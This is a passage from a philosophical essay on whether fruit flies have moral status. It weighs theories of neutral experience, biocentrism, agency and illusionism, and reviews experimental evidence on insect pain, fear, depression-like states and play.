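He applies this to a mosquito. If it is buzzing around his house and he can easily let it out, he should do that rather than kill it. If it lands on his arm, his interest in avoiding a bite is enough to justify killing it. The same reasoning would apply to the neutral fruit fly, but because it doesn't bite, there would more often be a reason to let it go.

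Psychological unity cannot fully support this conclusion. Weak unity can make a loss smaller, but if neutral experiences are worth nothing to a fly, it loses nothing when it loses a future full of them, however closely connected they would have been. Lamey has to assume that bare experience is good for the insect that has it, which Smithies denies.

It is also hard to keep Lamey's insect neutral. If its hunger feels unpleasant, the insect is sentient. Godfrey-Smith points out that bad experiences include stress, alarm, fear and frustration as well as pain, so a neutral fly would have to lack all of these. He once wondered whether insects might have experiences but not feel pain, though he now takes this possibility less seriously. Lamey accepts that if insects turn out to feel pleasure and pain, it will be hard to find a principled reason for giving them negligible moral status.

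### Does the Vulcan help the fly?

A Vulcan and a neutral fly are both conscious, and neither can feel good or bad. But only the Vulcan has long-term projects and beliefs about what is worth doing. If killing the Vulcan to save an hour's drive seems monstrous, that might be because of its projects, its beliefs, its consciousness, or some combination.

We can test this by imagining the Vulcan without its projects and beliefs. It would still see colours and hear sounds, but it would be close to the simple blob, and Chalmers is unsure whether the blob has any moral status. He says that conscious thought and the experience of acting are probably what matter in the Vulcan's case. The Vulcan is therefore a good counterexample to the claim that only feeling matters morally, but gives little support to the claim that bare experience does.

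Unlike a blob, a fly searches for food and avoids danger. We can imagine two neutral flies that behave in exactly the same way. The *watching fly* experiences light and smells, but it moves without any experience of trying or wanting. The *acting fly* also experiences an urge to approach fruit, though the urge feels neither good nor bad.

| Does it have moral status? | Affective sentientism | Motivational sentientism | Consciousness sentientism |
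|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling fly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Acting fly | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Watching fly | No | No | Yes |

The acting fly only "perhaps" meets Roelofs's condition because Smithies describes that condition as a kind of consciousness that can *rationally* motivate action, and a bare urge may not count as rational motivation. The acting fly is more like Radioman than a Vulcan in this respect, because it has an urge to approach fruit but takes no pleasure in the prospect and has no belief that fruit is worth having.

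Chalmers's better reply to Smithies is that Vulcans judge their goals to be important, but that reply does not apply to such a fly. Chalmers would have to rely on his claim that Radioman's desire gives Radioman at least some reason to turn on radios. If that claim is right, the fly may have a very weak interest in reaching the fruit. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the fly's urge should matter.

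### A welfare level of zero

The watching fly does not even have an urge, so its moral status would have to come from experience alone. Van der Deijl (2025), in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, argues that this is enough. He uses "sentience" to mean consciousness in general, and his conclusion covers every conscious being, including those he calls Neutrals, whose experience contains nothing good or bad for them. Shelly Kagan had imagined a creature that occasionally experiences blue and nothing else, and suggested that this might not be enough for moral status.

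Van der Deijl imagines a woman, Constanze, whose medical condition leaves her conscious but keeps her welfare at exactly zero. A treatment would let her have good experiences again. If we could easily give it to her and didn't, we would clearly wrong her, so she has moral status even though her present experiences are worth nothing to her. He thinks the same would be true if she had been born with the condition.

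An affective sentientist could say that Constanze still has the capacity for pleasure, and that her illness is only blocking it. Van der Deijl replies that this depends on a sense of "capacity" that nobody has clearly defined. If a capacity is something a being can exercise now, Constanze doesn't have the capacity for pleasure. If it is something a being could come to exercise with help or time, then a frozen embryo has the capacity for pleasure too, even though it has no experience.

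Defining the capacity for good and bad feelings as having the relevant parts of the brain intact has a consequence that is hard to believe. Van der Deijl imagines a patient, El, who has to stay conscious during surgery. Her doctors can use a drug to switch off the brain centres that produce these feelings, or they can remove the centres and put them back afterwards. El's experience is the same either way, but if moral status depended on having the centres intact, she would keep it if given the drug and temporarily lose it if the centres were removed.

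His own explanation is that once there is something it is like to be someone, the question of how good it is to be her has an answer, which can be "neither good nor bad". On this view, a stone has no level of welfare, while a Neutral has a level of zero, much as having no bank account differs from having an empty one. Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, also holds that consciousness is what makes something capable of being better or worse off, and defends this against the objection that some conscious subjects might necessarily have a welfare of zero. Smithies would say that a Neutral has no level of welfare, because nothing matters to it.

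Constanze is a more persuasive case than the watching fly, partly because we imagine a human patient with a life to return to. Van der Deijl tries to avoid this problem by comparing a Neutral with a robot that has no experience. He thinks that if we could either give the Neutral good experiences or make the robot conscious and happy, choosing the robot would be unfair to the Neutral. By the same reasoning, somebody who could give a watching fly the capacity for pleasure would have some reason to do so for the fly's sake.

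At present nobody can do that, and a fly with a welfare level of zero has little other protection. It cannot feel pain, and killing it would deprive it of nothing good unless someone had been about to give it the capacity for pleasure. Van der Deijl's argument could therefore show that the watching fly has moral status without giving us any reason not to swat it.

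## Can an organism without any experience matter for its own sake?

The fly without experience lacks even the watching fly's experience of light and smells, but it still escapes from heat, finds rotting fruit and lays its eggs there. Affective sentientism and consciousness sentientism both imply that it has no moral status. Anyone who disagrees has to point to something else about it that matters, usually that it is alive or that it pursues goals. A more radical suggestion is that consciousness isn't what makes anything matter, in which case the fly's lack of it would not count against its having moral status.

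### A good of its own

Biocentrism is the view that every living thing has moral status because it is alive. In *The Ethics of Respect for Nature*, Taylor (1981) builds a version of this view from a moral attitude he calls respect for nature and a set of beliefs that make the attitude appropriate. One of these beliefs is that each organism is a "teleological (goal-directed) centre of life". The phrase comes from Taylor's later book, and Moosavi quotes it in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*.

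Sunlight helps a maple grow, repair its bark and make seeds, and acid rain hinders it. So sunlight is good for the maple and acid rain is bad for it, whether or not anybody likes maples. In Taylor's terms, the maple has a *good of its own*. He accepts that this alone doesn't oblige anyone to help it. But he thinks that people who see organisms this way, and who stop regarding humans as inherently superior to other species, will come to treat each organism's good as worth protecting for that organism's sake.

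Singer would object that nothing matters *to* a maple. Biocentrists reply that having an interest in something is different from taking an interest in it. An eighteenth-century sailor had an interest in getting vitamin C, though he had never heard of it or wanted it. This example supports only part of the biocentrists' case, because scurvy hurts and can end a life that the sailor cares about. The maple has no feelings and doesn't care about its life, so biocentrists still have to explain why its interests should count.

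Even if a fruit fly has no experiences, it has a good of its own as clearly as a maple tree does. Insecticide is bad for it and ripe fruit is good for it. If having a good of one's own is enough for moral status, we don't need to find out whether flies feel anything before deciding whether they matter.

Taylor also holds that all organisms have equal inherent worth. Gene Spitler objected that killing insects and wildflowers would then be as bad as killing people, and Taylor replied in *In Defense of Biocentrism* (1983). *Reverence for Life as a Viable Environmental Virtue* (Kawall 2003) discusses another version of the objection, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar. Taylor lets people defend themselves against dangerous organisms, so someone with cholera may take antibiotics. But a stranger who sends her the antibiotics is not defending himself. He is helping one organism kill a vast number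 of others that, on Taylor's view, have the same worth. It is hard to believe that he does anything wrong, and the obvious explanation is that the bacteria matter far less than the patient, if they matter at all.

### How small could the status be?

Biocentrists don't have to value all organisms equally. Gary Varner holds that all organisms, including plants, have interests that give us reasons to act, but that more important interests can override them. He thinks that the death of a being with desires is generally worse than the death of a being without any. He also gives special importance to "ground projects", the long-term projects that are crucial to a person's identity, and thinks it is better to eat other organisms, for example, than to give up such a project. Robin Attfield also values the good of every living being, but not equally, as Carter (2005) explains in *Inegalitarian Biocentric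 Consequentialism*.

On a view like Varner's, a fly with no experience and no desires would have the same moral status as grass. There would be some reason not to kill it, but almost any human purpose could outweigh that reason. This is close to the primitive moral status we are looking for.

The value of the simplest lives would have to be extremely small. Baking a loaf of bread kills tens of billions of yeast cells. Suppose each loaf kills fifty billion, a person's life counts for a trillion times as much as a yeast cell's, and these values add up. Baking twenty loaves would then be as bad as killing someone. A biocentrist could avoid this conclusion by choosing a much larger ratio or by giving persons lexical priority over yeast.

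Agar worries that if people's desires always come first, the good of other organisms, such as horseshoe crabs, will never affect what anyone should do. Someone will always want a nicer house or parts for a games console. Varner can reply that his principles hold only in general, but then he needs to say when the exceptions apply.

Kawall thinks that most of us already give some weight to life itself. Suppose you are about to step on a small insect on the pavement and could easily avoid it by moving your foot an inch or two. Most people would say that you should. Kawall stipulates that your shoes would stay clean either way and that the insect is neither rare nor beautiful. He adds that people who deny that insects have minds react in the same way, and that people tend to react similarly to a small plant. He concludes that we value the insect simply because it is alive.

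There are other explanations. People who deny that insects have minds may be unsure, and avoiding the insect is easy. The plant is a better test, but many of us would also step around an intricate sand pattern that someone had made and abandoned, even though it is not alive. We seem to dislike destroying complicated things for no reason. Few people mind boiling yeast, although yeast is alive.

The same difficulty affects a thought experiment by Richard Routley, which Attfield describes in *The Ethics of the Environment* (2008). The last man on Earth, who is about to die, chops down a tree for no good reason. Many people think he acts wrongly, although nobody will ever miss the tree. Critics reply that he falls short of a human ideal, as a vandal does. Attfield reports the response that there must already be something wrong with vandalism. That seems right, but the reason could be that the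 world is better with trees in it, which is different from a reason to spare this tree for its own sake.

If a fly's life has some value, we still need to know what that value requires of us. The philosopher Mark Michael holds that sparing a pesky fly is praiseworthy but not a duty. Kawall imagines someone who meets a pesky fly on each of a hundred summer nights and swats every one. On Michael's view, she never fails in a duty, but Kawall thinks she should spare the flies at least sometimes. He rejects a quota, such as sparing one fly in five, because it would let her spare flies for a week and then kill them with a clear conscience for the next month. He thinks we should ask instead whether she has the virtue of reverence for life, which shows in her conduct over time, as an honest person's respect for truth does.

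Kawall's approach explains how a very weak reason could affect someone's behaviour without controlling it. It does not establish that such a reason exists, and he says he isn't trying to show why we should value living things. Davion (2006), in *Itch Scratching, Patio Building, and Pesky Flies*, complains that valuing all life gives no practical help to anyone making policy. Even if that is true, the fly could still matter slightly, because a reason too weak to change any policy could be strong enough to make someone open a window to let it out.

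### Wheelbarrows have functions too

A more basic problem for biocentrism is that artifacts also have parts that serve a purpose. Basl and Sandler, in *The good of non-sentient entities*, use natural selection to explain what it means for an organism to have goals. A flower makes nectar because its ancestors' nectar attracted pollinators, which helped those ancestors reproduce. That history is why the nectar is *for* attracting pollinators. But a wheelbarrow's handles also have a history, since its designer chose them so that people could push it. If the nectar's history gives the flower a good of its own, the handles' history seems to give the wheelbarrow one too.

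Basl and Sandler consider several ways to avoid this conclusion. Saying that organisms are alive and wheelbarrows are not only restates the difference without explaining why it matters. Organisms respond to changes and repair themselves, but a computer also speeds up its fan when its processor gets hot. A natural origin isn't necessary either, because a microbe built in a laboratory would need nutrients just as much as a wild one. Nor does being made for human use rule out having a good of one's own, since people bred sheepdogs to use them, and breaking a sheepdog's leg is still bad for the dog.

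They conclude that artefacts do have a good of their own, so rust is bad for a car and not only for its owner. But they deny that this requires us to consider the car's good when deciding what to do. In a later book, *The Death of the Ethic of Life*, Basl presents biocentrists with a dilemma. If they reject the account based on selection, they can't explain how anything can be good for a plant. If they accept it and think that such a good gives moral status, they have to give moral status to wheelbarrows.

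The account based on selection has another odd consequence. Imagine that molecules in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact duplicate of a fruit fly. The duplicate has no ancestors, so selection did not give its parts any purpose. If fruit flies have no experience, insecticide would therefore be bad for an ordinary fly but not for its duplicate. Basl and Sandler accept this kind of result because they know of no better account of what is good for organisms without feelings.

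Moosavi thinks they have misunderstood how functions relate to interests. Suppose a stick floating down a river gets caught against a rock, and the backwash that the stick creates keeps it there. The backwash explains why the stick stays where it is, but we wouldn't say that the stick is there *in order to* create backwash, or that staying there benefits it. Moosavi concludes that no purely causal history can show that something is good for anyone.

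Moosavi prefers a theory on which having a function implies benefiting someone or something. A heart makes a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping is its function, because only the pumping benefits the animal. Similarly, a car makes noise and moves people around, but only moving people is its function, because that is what people want from cars. Without human purposes, the car would have no functions, whereas a tree's roots would still have theirs. Since no outsider's interests explain the function of the roots, she argues that the tree must be the beneficiary.

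This also deals with organisms that people have designed. Moosavi's example is a Merino sheep, whose long wool serves our purposes while its heart and legs serve the sheep. Similarly, geneticists keep some strains of laboratory fruit fly with curly wings, which help them tell at a glance which flies carry particular genes, but the fly's gut still serves the fly.

Moosavi's reply is the best answer to the artefact objection, but it depends on a disputed theory of functions, as she acknowledges. Many philosophers of biology think we can explain functions without mentioning benefits. Someone who doubts that anything can be good for a plant could use this dispute to argue that roots help a tree survive, but that survival benefits the tree only if its life is worth something to it.

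Even if Moosavi is right, she has shown only that a fly without experience has interests, and she says that having interests is at best necessary for moral status. To show that such interests do not matter, Basl imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her machines before she dies, and judges that she has no obligation to spare them. Moosavi points out that the obligation could be missing either because machines' interests do not matter or because machines have no interests. If machines have no interests, the example does not show whether a fly's interests matter.

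### Wanting without feeling

A plant has a good of its own, but it doesn't want anything. Perhaps moral status requires wanting things, but not experiencing the wanting. In *How to Count Animals, More or Less*, Shelly Kagan argues that agency can be enough for moral status. He imagines a distant planet of robots that evolved naturally. They have families, art and politics, and they make plans and act on them, but they have no experiences. A scientist from Earth captures a young robot and is about to cut it open to see how it works. Its mother arrives and begs him to stop.

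Kagan thinks that dissecting the young robot would be wrong because these beings have preferences about how their lives go, and the scientist would be disregarding those preferences. The case has an advantage over the maple because we can describe what the robot loses in terms of what it is trying to do. But it may also mislead us, because a mother begging for her child's life seems so distressed that it is hard to remember she feels nothing.

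Even if we accept Kagan's judgment about the robots, it may not extend to a fly, which lacks their culture, language and long-term plans. As with the Vulcan, we can't assume that a judgment about a sophisticated being also holds for a much simpler one.

The answer depends partly on what a preference is. On the usual functional account, as Chalmers describes it, a being that desires something tends to do what it thinks will bring that thing about. A simple reflex doesn't count as a desire on this account. If a fly always jumped when its feet got hot, whatever else was going on, we could describe the process without mentioning anything it wanted.

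Suppose instead that a hungry fly will cross a bitter surface to reach sugar, that a fed fly will not, and that either will take a different route if it has learned that the usual one is dangerous. These flies would be weighing sugar against bitterness and using what they have learned to get what they need. It seems reasonable to call this a simple preference, and a fly could have such a preference without feeling anything.

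But a robot vacuum cleaner stops cleaning when its battery is low and finds its way back to the charger, even if we have moved the furniture. If flexible pursuit of a goal is enough for moral status, the vacuum cleaner probably has some. Kagan's supporters could accept this, or they could require something more, such as an ability to form new goals or to represent a preferred future, though each added requirement makes a fly less likely to qualify.

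If preferences are all that matter, the fly has a weak claim to have its present urges satisfied and perhaps no claim to go on living. Moving it away from the sugar frustrates an urge it has now, but killing it painlessly after it has eaten frustrates very little, because it has no plans for the future.

### Kammerer's case against consciousness

So far the fly's lack of experience has looked like a serious disadvantage that something else about the fly has to make up for. The philosopher François Kammerer argued in 2022 that it probably isn't one. He starts from materialism, the view that the mind is nothing over and above physical processes. He thinks that materialists have to choose between two positions:

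- On *strong illusionism*, phenomenal consciousness (the "what it is like" of experience) does not exist. It only seems to.
- On *reductive materialism*, it exists and is a physical process, but it is very different from how it seems when we attend to our own minds.

If strong illusionism is true, nobody has phenomenal consciousness, so it can't be what gives anyone moral status. Kammerer also gives two arguments that consciousness would still be the wrong thing to look for if reductive materialism were true, which is harder to show.

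One problem with basing moral status on consciousness concerns borderline cases. If consciousness is a physical process, the word refers to whatever process in us lies behind our sense of having experiences. Other animals have processes that resemble ours in some respects and differ in others. For some animals, there may be no fact about whether the resemblance is close enough to count as consciousness. Even if we knew everything about their brains, we would have to decide how to use the word. Kammerer thinks that a being's moral status cannot depend on a decision like that.

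The other concerns our reasons for thinking that consciousness matters. Most moral beliefs are open to doubt, but anyone who has felt pain seems to see directly that it is bad. If introspection systematically misleads us about what experiences are, though, we have less reason to trust it about their value. Kammerer thinks the belief that pain is bad in itself then becomes an ordinary value judgment, which could be mistaken, as many confident judgments have been.

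Kammerer would base ethics mainly on desires instead of consciousness. In his view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants it to stop, not because of how it feels. We can describe desires by what they do, so we don't need introspection to find out which animals have them. Desires come in many degrees and kinds, from the most basic valuing, which even bacteria might have, to the reflective way people care about their lives. He thinks these differences matter morally, so he doesn't want desire to become a single test that everything either passes or fails.

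If strong illusionism is true, none of the three flies has phenomenal consciousness, and neither do we. We would then have to ask what the real insect wants, how strongly it wants it, and how complex its desires are, rather than which of the three descriptions fits it. A fly would probably rank near the bottom on these measures, and would have a little moral status.

People who reject materialism can reject the whole argument, but materialists can reply to it too. Kammerer objects that consciousness has borderline cases, yet desire, the standard he proposes, also has a great many. He can say that desire comes in degrees, so a small difference in desire makes only a small difference in status. But someone who thinks that consciousness matters could say the same of consciousness, which would greatly weaken his objection.

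Kammerer's second argument also threatens his own proposal. Leaving an animal's desire for relief unsatisfied seems bad partly because we know what it is like to be in pain and want it to stop. If we can't trust that knowledge, it is unclear why a frustrated desire should matter more than a thermostat that never reaches its target temperature. Kammerer admits that his view leaves hard questions about how to justify any belief about value. He may have shown that we should be less confident that consciousness matters, without giving us reason to be more confident that desire does.

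### One human or five zombies

We can test these proposals by comparing beings that differ only in whether they are conscious. A philosophical zombie is as much like a human as possible but has no consciousness. Some philosophers imagine an exact physical copy of a person, but Chalmers says a being that merely behaves or functions like a person would do just as well for his purposes. He puts zombies in the same kind of trolley case as the Vulcans and asks us to ignore any benefits the zombies might bring to others.

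| The choice | What saving the conscious being suggests | Chalmers's own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| One human or one zombie | Consciousness counts for something | Save the human (strong) |
| One human or five zombies | Zombies do not have full moral status | Save the human (fairly strong) |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Zombies have no moral status | Unclear |

Chalmers reports that saving the human in the five-zombie dilemma is a common but not universal judgment, and that people are widely divided over the chicken. If he had to choose between killing a chicken and killing a planet of zombies, he would kill the chicken, partly because he might be wrong about zombies. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that each zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand of them, and a planet has far more than a thousand. His choice therefore doesn't show that he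 thinks zombies matter.

Saving the chicken would not quite prove that zombies have no moral status, either. Someone might think that zombies matter a little but that conscious beings have lexical priority over them. On that view, we should save the chicken, but it would still be wrong to destroy a zombie for fun. To find out whether zombies have any status, we need a case in which no conscious being stands to gain or lose. Kagan's robot case comes close, though the scientist's curiosity gives him some reason to proceed.

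Human zombies are alive and pursue complicated goals. If all organisms had equal worth, as Taylor claims, five zombies should count for more than one human. The same would follow if agency alone gave full moral status, since these zombies make plans as we do. Anyone who would save one human over five zombies therefore has a reason to reject both claims. But life or agency could still give a being *some* moral status, and consciousness could add a great deal more.

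Kammerer would not accept this use of the cases. If strong illusionism is true, the human on the track lacks phenomenal consciousness too, so our judgment cannot be responding to a real difference between her and the zombie. On his view, the strong feeling that she matters more comes from the introspective confidence he is trying to undermine. His position is consistent, but it requires us to give up the judgment about one human and one zombie, which is the one Chalmers is most confident in.

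Chalmers is sympathetic to the view that only conscious beings have moral status, but he does not think it is obvious. He says it would not be unreasonable to hold that a being could have partial moral status, and perhaps even full status, without consciousness. Intelligence, rationality and agency might each count toward moral status. He also notes that many people think a tree or a forest matters for its own sake. If they are right, then a philosophical zombie, which has no consciousness, presumably matters for its own sake too.

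His explanation of why consciousness matters allows for this. He suggests that things can be meaningful only to a conscious being, and that this is why knowledge, friendship or getting what one wants can be valuable for someone. A forest might still have what he calls partial welfare, because some things would be good for it even though nothing would be meaningful to it.

A fly without experience has a weaker claim to moral status than the zombies do. A planet's worth of such flies would be alive, pursue food and avoid danger, but they would have no projects and no thoughts about what is worth doing. Someone who would sacrifice the chicken to save a planet of zombies, because zombies reason and make plans, could consistently save the chicken rather than a planet of these flies. To prefer the flies, one would have to give some weight to very simple goals or to life itself. If life alone is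 enough, the same choice would arise between the chicken and a planet covered in moss.

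## Are fruit flies sentient?

The feeling fly, the neutral fly and the fly without experience can all behave the same way, so it is hard to tell which of them real fruit flies resemble. Because flies cannot report what they feel, researchers look for indirect signs in the flies' brains and behaviour, and they disagree about what those signs show.

### The fly's brain

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the neurons in the brain of one adult female fruit fly and the connections between them. The map, or connectome, contains 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. For comparison, the paper gives figures of about 3,000 neurons for the brain of a newly hatched fly larva and about 300 for the roundworm *C. elegans*. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times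 as many as the adult fly's.

The fly's brain is small but complex. It contains more than 8,400 types of cell, and its synapses are at least seven times as densely packed as those in the mammalian cortex. Flies use it to see, smell, walk, fly, find their way over long distances, interact with other flies and form long-term memories.

We can't conclude much from the number of neurons alone. About four-fifths of the neurons in a human brain are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, yet the few people born without a cerebellum are conscious. So what neurons do and how they connect must matter too. A fly's brain may still be too small for consciousness, but nobody knows what consciousness requires.

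Researchers can use a connectome to check whether the fly has the connections that a particular theory requires for consciousness, but not whether the theory is true. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans* since the 1980s, and it hasn't settled whether the worm feels anything.

### Eight criteria for pain

*Can insects feel pain?* (Gibbons, Crump and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 studies of six major groups of insects, using eight criteria that Jonathan Birch and colleagues had developed a year earlier to assess octopuses, crabs and related animals. Four of the criteria concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour.

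| Criterion | Do adult flies meet it? | Also found in |
|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors (nerve cells that respond to harmful stimuli) | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Brain regions that combine information from several senses | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Yes | Unconscious humans |
| Responses to harm that drugs or the animal's own chemicals can alter | Yes | Unconscious humans |
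| Trading off harm against reward | Yes | No example given |
| Flexible self-protection, such as tending a wound | Not established | Decerebrate rats |
| Learning to associate other things with harm, or learning new ways to avoid it | Yes | Decerebrate cats (basic forms) |
| Seeking out painkillers when injured | Not established | No example given |

Adult flies met six criteria with high or very high confidence, which Birch's framework counts as strong evidence of pain. In a summary of the review, Barrett, Chittka and colleagues explain that "very high confidence" means there is no reasonable doubt that the animals satisfy a criterion, while "high confidence" means some remains. The ratings measure confidence that flies meet each criterion, not confidence that they feel pain. For example, we can be certain that a fly has nociceptors without knowing whether a burn hurts it.

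The examples in the last column come from *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025). In a decerebrate animal, surgeons have removed the higher parts of the brain or cut their connections to the rest of the body. Most researchers think that decerebrate animals and unconscious people have no experiences, so the criteria they meet cannot guarantee experience. Fischer and colleagues accept this and emphasise that "strong evidence" need not make sentience more likely than not.

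The unconscious humans are a weaker counterexample than they seem. The criteria are meant to identify species that can feel pain, and unconscious humans have nociceptors and integrative brain regions because they belong to a species that feels pain when awake. The decerebrate rats and cats are a more serious problem for the criteria, because they show that an animal can protect an injury or learn from harm without the parts of the brain that supposedly produce its experience.

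None of these examples involves trading off harm against reward, which makes that criterion especially important for flies. Hungry flies are less likely than well-fed ones to jump away from extreme heat. Decapitated flies can still jump, but hunger doesn't affect how likely they are to do so, so the brain must be involved in the effect of hunger. In a 2011 experiment by Karla Kaun and colleagues, flies crossed an electrified surface to reach an odour they had learned to associate with alcohol.

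The fly's brain may be comparing harms and rewards on a single scale, as pleasure and pain seem to let us do. But hunger might just turn down the response to heat, without any comparison. The alcohol experiment is harder to explain that way, because the flies were responding to something they had learned. The same is true of the bumblebees in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, which tolerated hot feeders more readily when these held sweeter syrup, and used memory to choose between feeders. Even so, a circuit could add up signals for and against approaching something without producing any feeling. Hungry *C. elegans* worms, which have only about 300 neurons, will cross a repellent barrier to reach an attractive smell.

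There is too little research to tell whether flies meet the two remaining criteria. *Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods* found no evidence that any insect, crustacean or spider prefers painkillers. Crump and colleagues discuss only one study of insects, in which injured honeybees took no more morphine than uninjured ones. They reply that insects lack the receptors that detect morphine, and that the bees may not have connected the drug's later effects with the feeder it came from. These are good reasons not to treat the result as a failure, but they also mean that the criterion remains untested.

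The number of criteria an animal meets depends partly on how much it has been studied. Fischer and colleagues estimate that birds would have met only three of the eight criteria with high confidence based on research published by 1969. Bees met four in the 2022 review, and *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* has since provided evidence for a fifth. So the fact that flies scored higher than bees doesn't by itself show that they are more likely to feel pain.

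The framework could also be stricter. An animal that fails a criterion gets the same score as one that hasn't been tested on it, and every criterion counts equally. Fischer and colleagues suggest taking failures into account and giving more weight to better indicators, such as seeking out painkillers, but they don't work out how flies would score under such a system. Many of the same people wrote the 2022 review and its later summaries and defences, so these publications don't provide independent support for one another.

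### Larvae

A fruit fly's nervous system changes a great deal between the larval and adult stages. Barrett, Miranda and colleagues report in *Grinding as a slaughter method for farmed black soldier fly* that larvae in the last stage before metamorphosis meet four of the eight criteria. Researchers had not assessed the other four, so the lower score could reflect a real difference or a lack of research. A newly hatched larva's very small brain is some reason to think the larva is less likely than an adult to feel pain, but the number of neurons is weak evidence, as it is for adults.

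A fruit fly larva can look as if it is in pain. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli peppers burn, normally has no effect on fruit flies because they lack the receptor for it. Asterisk's *The Case for Insect Consciousness* describes an experiment in which a team in Korea put the human capsaicin receptor into the flies' nociceptors. The modified larvae curled up, rolled and thrashed when the team brushed capsaicin on them.

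This shows that activating nociceptors is enough to make a larva roll, but the neurons could trigger the movement directly, as human nociceptors do when a person's hand jerks away from a hot pan before the person feels pain.

### After losing a leg

Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization*, looked for something like chronic pain in adult flies. They cut off the right middle leg of week-old flies and later put them on a surface heated in stages. Uninjured flies rarely tried to escape at 38°C, but at 42°C each fly made about three escape attempts per minute. Injured flies tried to escape at 38°C as well.

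This hypersensitivity was absent for the first two days, appeared by the fifth, peaked by the seventh and lasted for more than three weeks. The injured flies walked at a normal speed and reacted to 42°C much as uninjured flies did, so they were not just more active. People with nerve injuries can develop a similar condition called allodynia, in which a harmless stimulus such as a light touch becomes painful.

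The researchers also found how the change happens. After the amputation, signals from the injured nerves killed about 40% of the inhibitory neurons in the ventral nerve cord, roughly the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord. These neurons release GABA, a chemical that quiets other neurons. When the researchers prevented the cells from dying, the injured flies did not become hypersensitive. When they made the heat-sensing neurons of uninjured flies less responsive to GABA, those flies also began to jump at 38°C.

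The injury removes inhibition from the escape circuit, so less heat triggers it. This explains the jumping without reference to any feeling. The researchers found no loss of GABA in the brain. In mammals too, according to *Descending control of nociception in insects?*, this kind of sensitisation can start at the site of the damage or in the spinal cord.

But a change in the nerve cord doesn't rule out pain. People with chronic nerve pain also seem to lose this kind of inhibition, and they feel pain because the amplified signals reach the brain. In flies, the escape triggered by stimulating a leg also depends on the brain. Khuong and colleagues have shown that flies have a mechanism that contributes to pain in humans, but not that it leads to pain in flies.

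The experiment is also limited because the researchers tested the flies on a warm surface. Someone with chronic pain may be in pain while lying still, and this experiment doesn't show whether an injured fly feels anything between tests. A more informative experiment would test whether injured flies, but not uninjured ones, come to prefer a place where they have received a painkiller. That preference would suggest that the injury had been bothering them.

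Others have since used similar tests. *Astrocyte store-operated calcium entry is required for centrally mediated neuropathic pain* uses the same amputation and describes 42°C as a temperature that healthy flies perceive as painful, although the experimenters measured jumping. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia* reports lasting hypersensitivity in an ant, *Lasius niger*. These results make it less likely that the original finding was a fluke, but like that finding, they don't establish that hypersensitive insects feel pain.

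### Shadows, vibration and a carousel

In 2015 William Gibson, David Anderson and colleagues studied whether flies can enter a state like fear. They repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena, as if a predator were overhead. With more shadows, the flies ran faster and hopped more, and they stayed agitated after the shadows stopped. The shadows also drove feeding flies away from their food, and the flies took longer to come back after more shadows.

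A reflex would normally end soon after the stimulus, so Gibson and colleagues inferred that the flies were in a lasting internal state. They modelled this state as a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and gradually drains away. Suppose, for illustration, that each shadow adds one unit and half of the total drains away before the next. The level just after each shadow would be 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. The level would therefore take longer to return to normal after several shadows than after one.

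The experiment gives good evidence of a persistent defensive state, but much weaker evidence that the state feels like anything. It builds up and fades gradually, as human fear does, but things without feelings can follow the same pattern, such as the water level in a leaking bucket. Simpler factors also affect how flies react to threats. *Altered reactivity to threatening stimuli in Drosophila models of Parkinson's disease* found that a fly's response to a passing shadow depends on how fast the fly is walking at the time.

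Other researchers have looked for states like depression. In 2017 Ariane-Saskia Ries, Roland Strauss and colleagues exposed flies to repeated vibration for three days. Afterwards the flies were less active and less willing to attempt a difficult climb. Lithium, which doctors prescribe for mood disorders, prevented this change. Sugar also helped, as did a chemical that the body converts into serotonin and that some people take as an antidepressant. Similarly, Crump and colleagues mention that a compound which reduces anxiety in vertebrates made fruit flies less inclined to avoid light.

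The drugs' effects show that flies and humans share some of the chemistry that regulates mood in us. Serotonin also affects movement, feeding and sleep, so a drug could make a fly more active without making it feel better. Crump and colleagues raise the same problem with painkillers, which can alter how insects move and learn.

Tests of judgment avoid part of this problem because they measure how an animal interprets something, not just how active it is. *When Do We Start Caring About Insect Welfare?* describes an experiment in which Melissa Bateson and colleagues taught honeybees that one odour meant a reward and another meant something unpleasant. They shook half the bees for a minute, then gave them all mixtures of the two odours. The shaken bees were more likely to respond as if a mixture meant something bad, much as anxious people tend to expect the worst. But stress might have changed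 how readily the bees responded without making them feel anxious.

Most of this research concerns bad states, but in 2025 Tilman Triphan, Wolf Huetteroth and colleagues looked for something like play. They gave flies access to a small spinning carousel. Some flies avoided it, while others kept returning and stayed on it for long periods. Riding it gave the flies no food or mates, so the researchers described the behaviour as play-like.

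If the flies enjoyed the ride, they are sentient. But the researchers suggest that being moved around may also help a fly calibrate its sense of its own movement. Evolution could have made flies seek out such movement without making it pleasant, just as the Vulcan can want something without liking it. The experiment shows that the carousel attracted some flies, but whether they enjoyed it remains open.

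### Barron and Klein's argument

In 2016, Barron and Klein argued that insects have subjective experience. They based their argument on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the most basic form of consciousness in vertebrates depends on the midbrain, a region underneath the cortex. The midbrain combines information about the animal's surroundings, body and needs. According to the theory, this gives the animal a unified model of itself in the world, which it uses to decide what to do next.

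Barron and Klein's argument has three steps:

1. In vertebrates, this kind of modelling in the midbrain is enough for subjective experience.
2. The insect brain contains structures that do the same job.
3. Insects therefore have subjective experience too.

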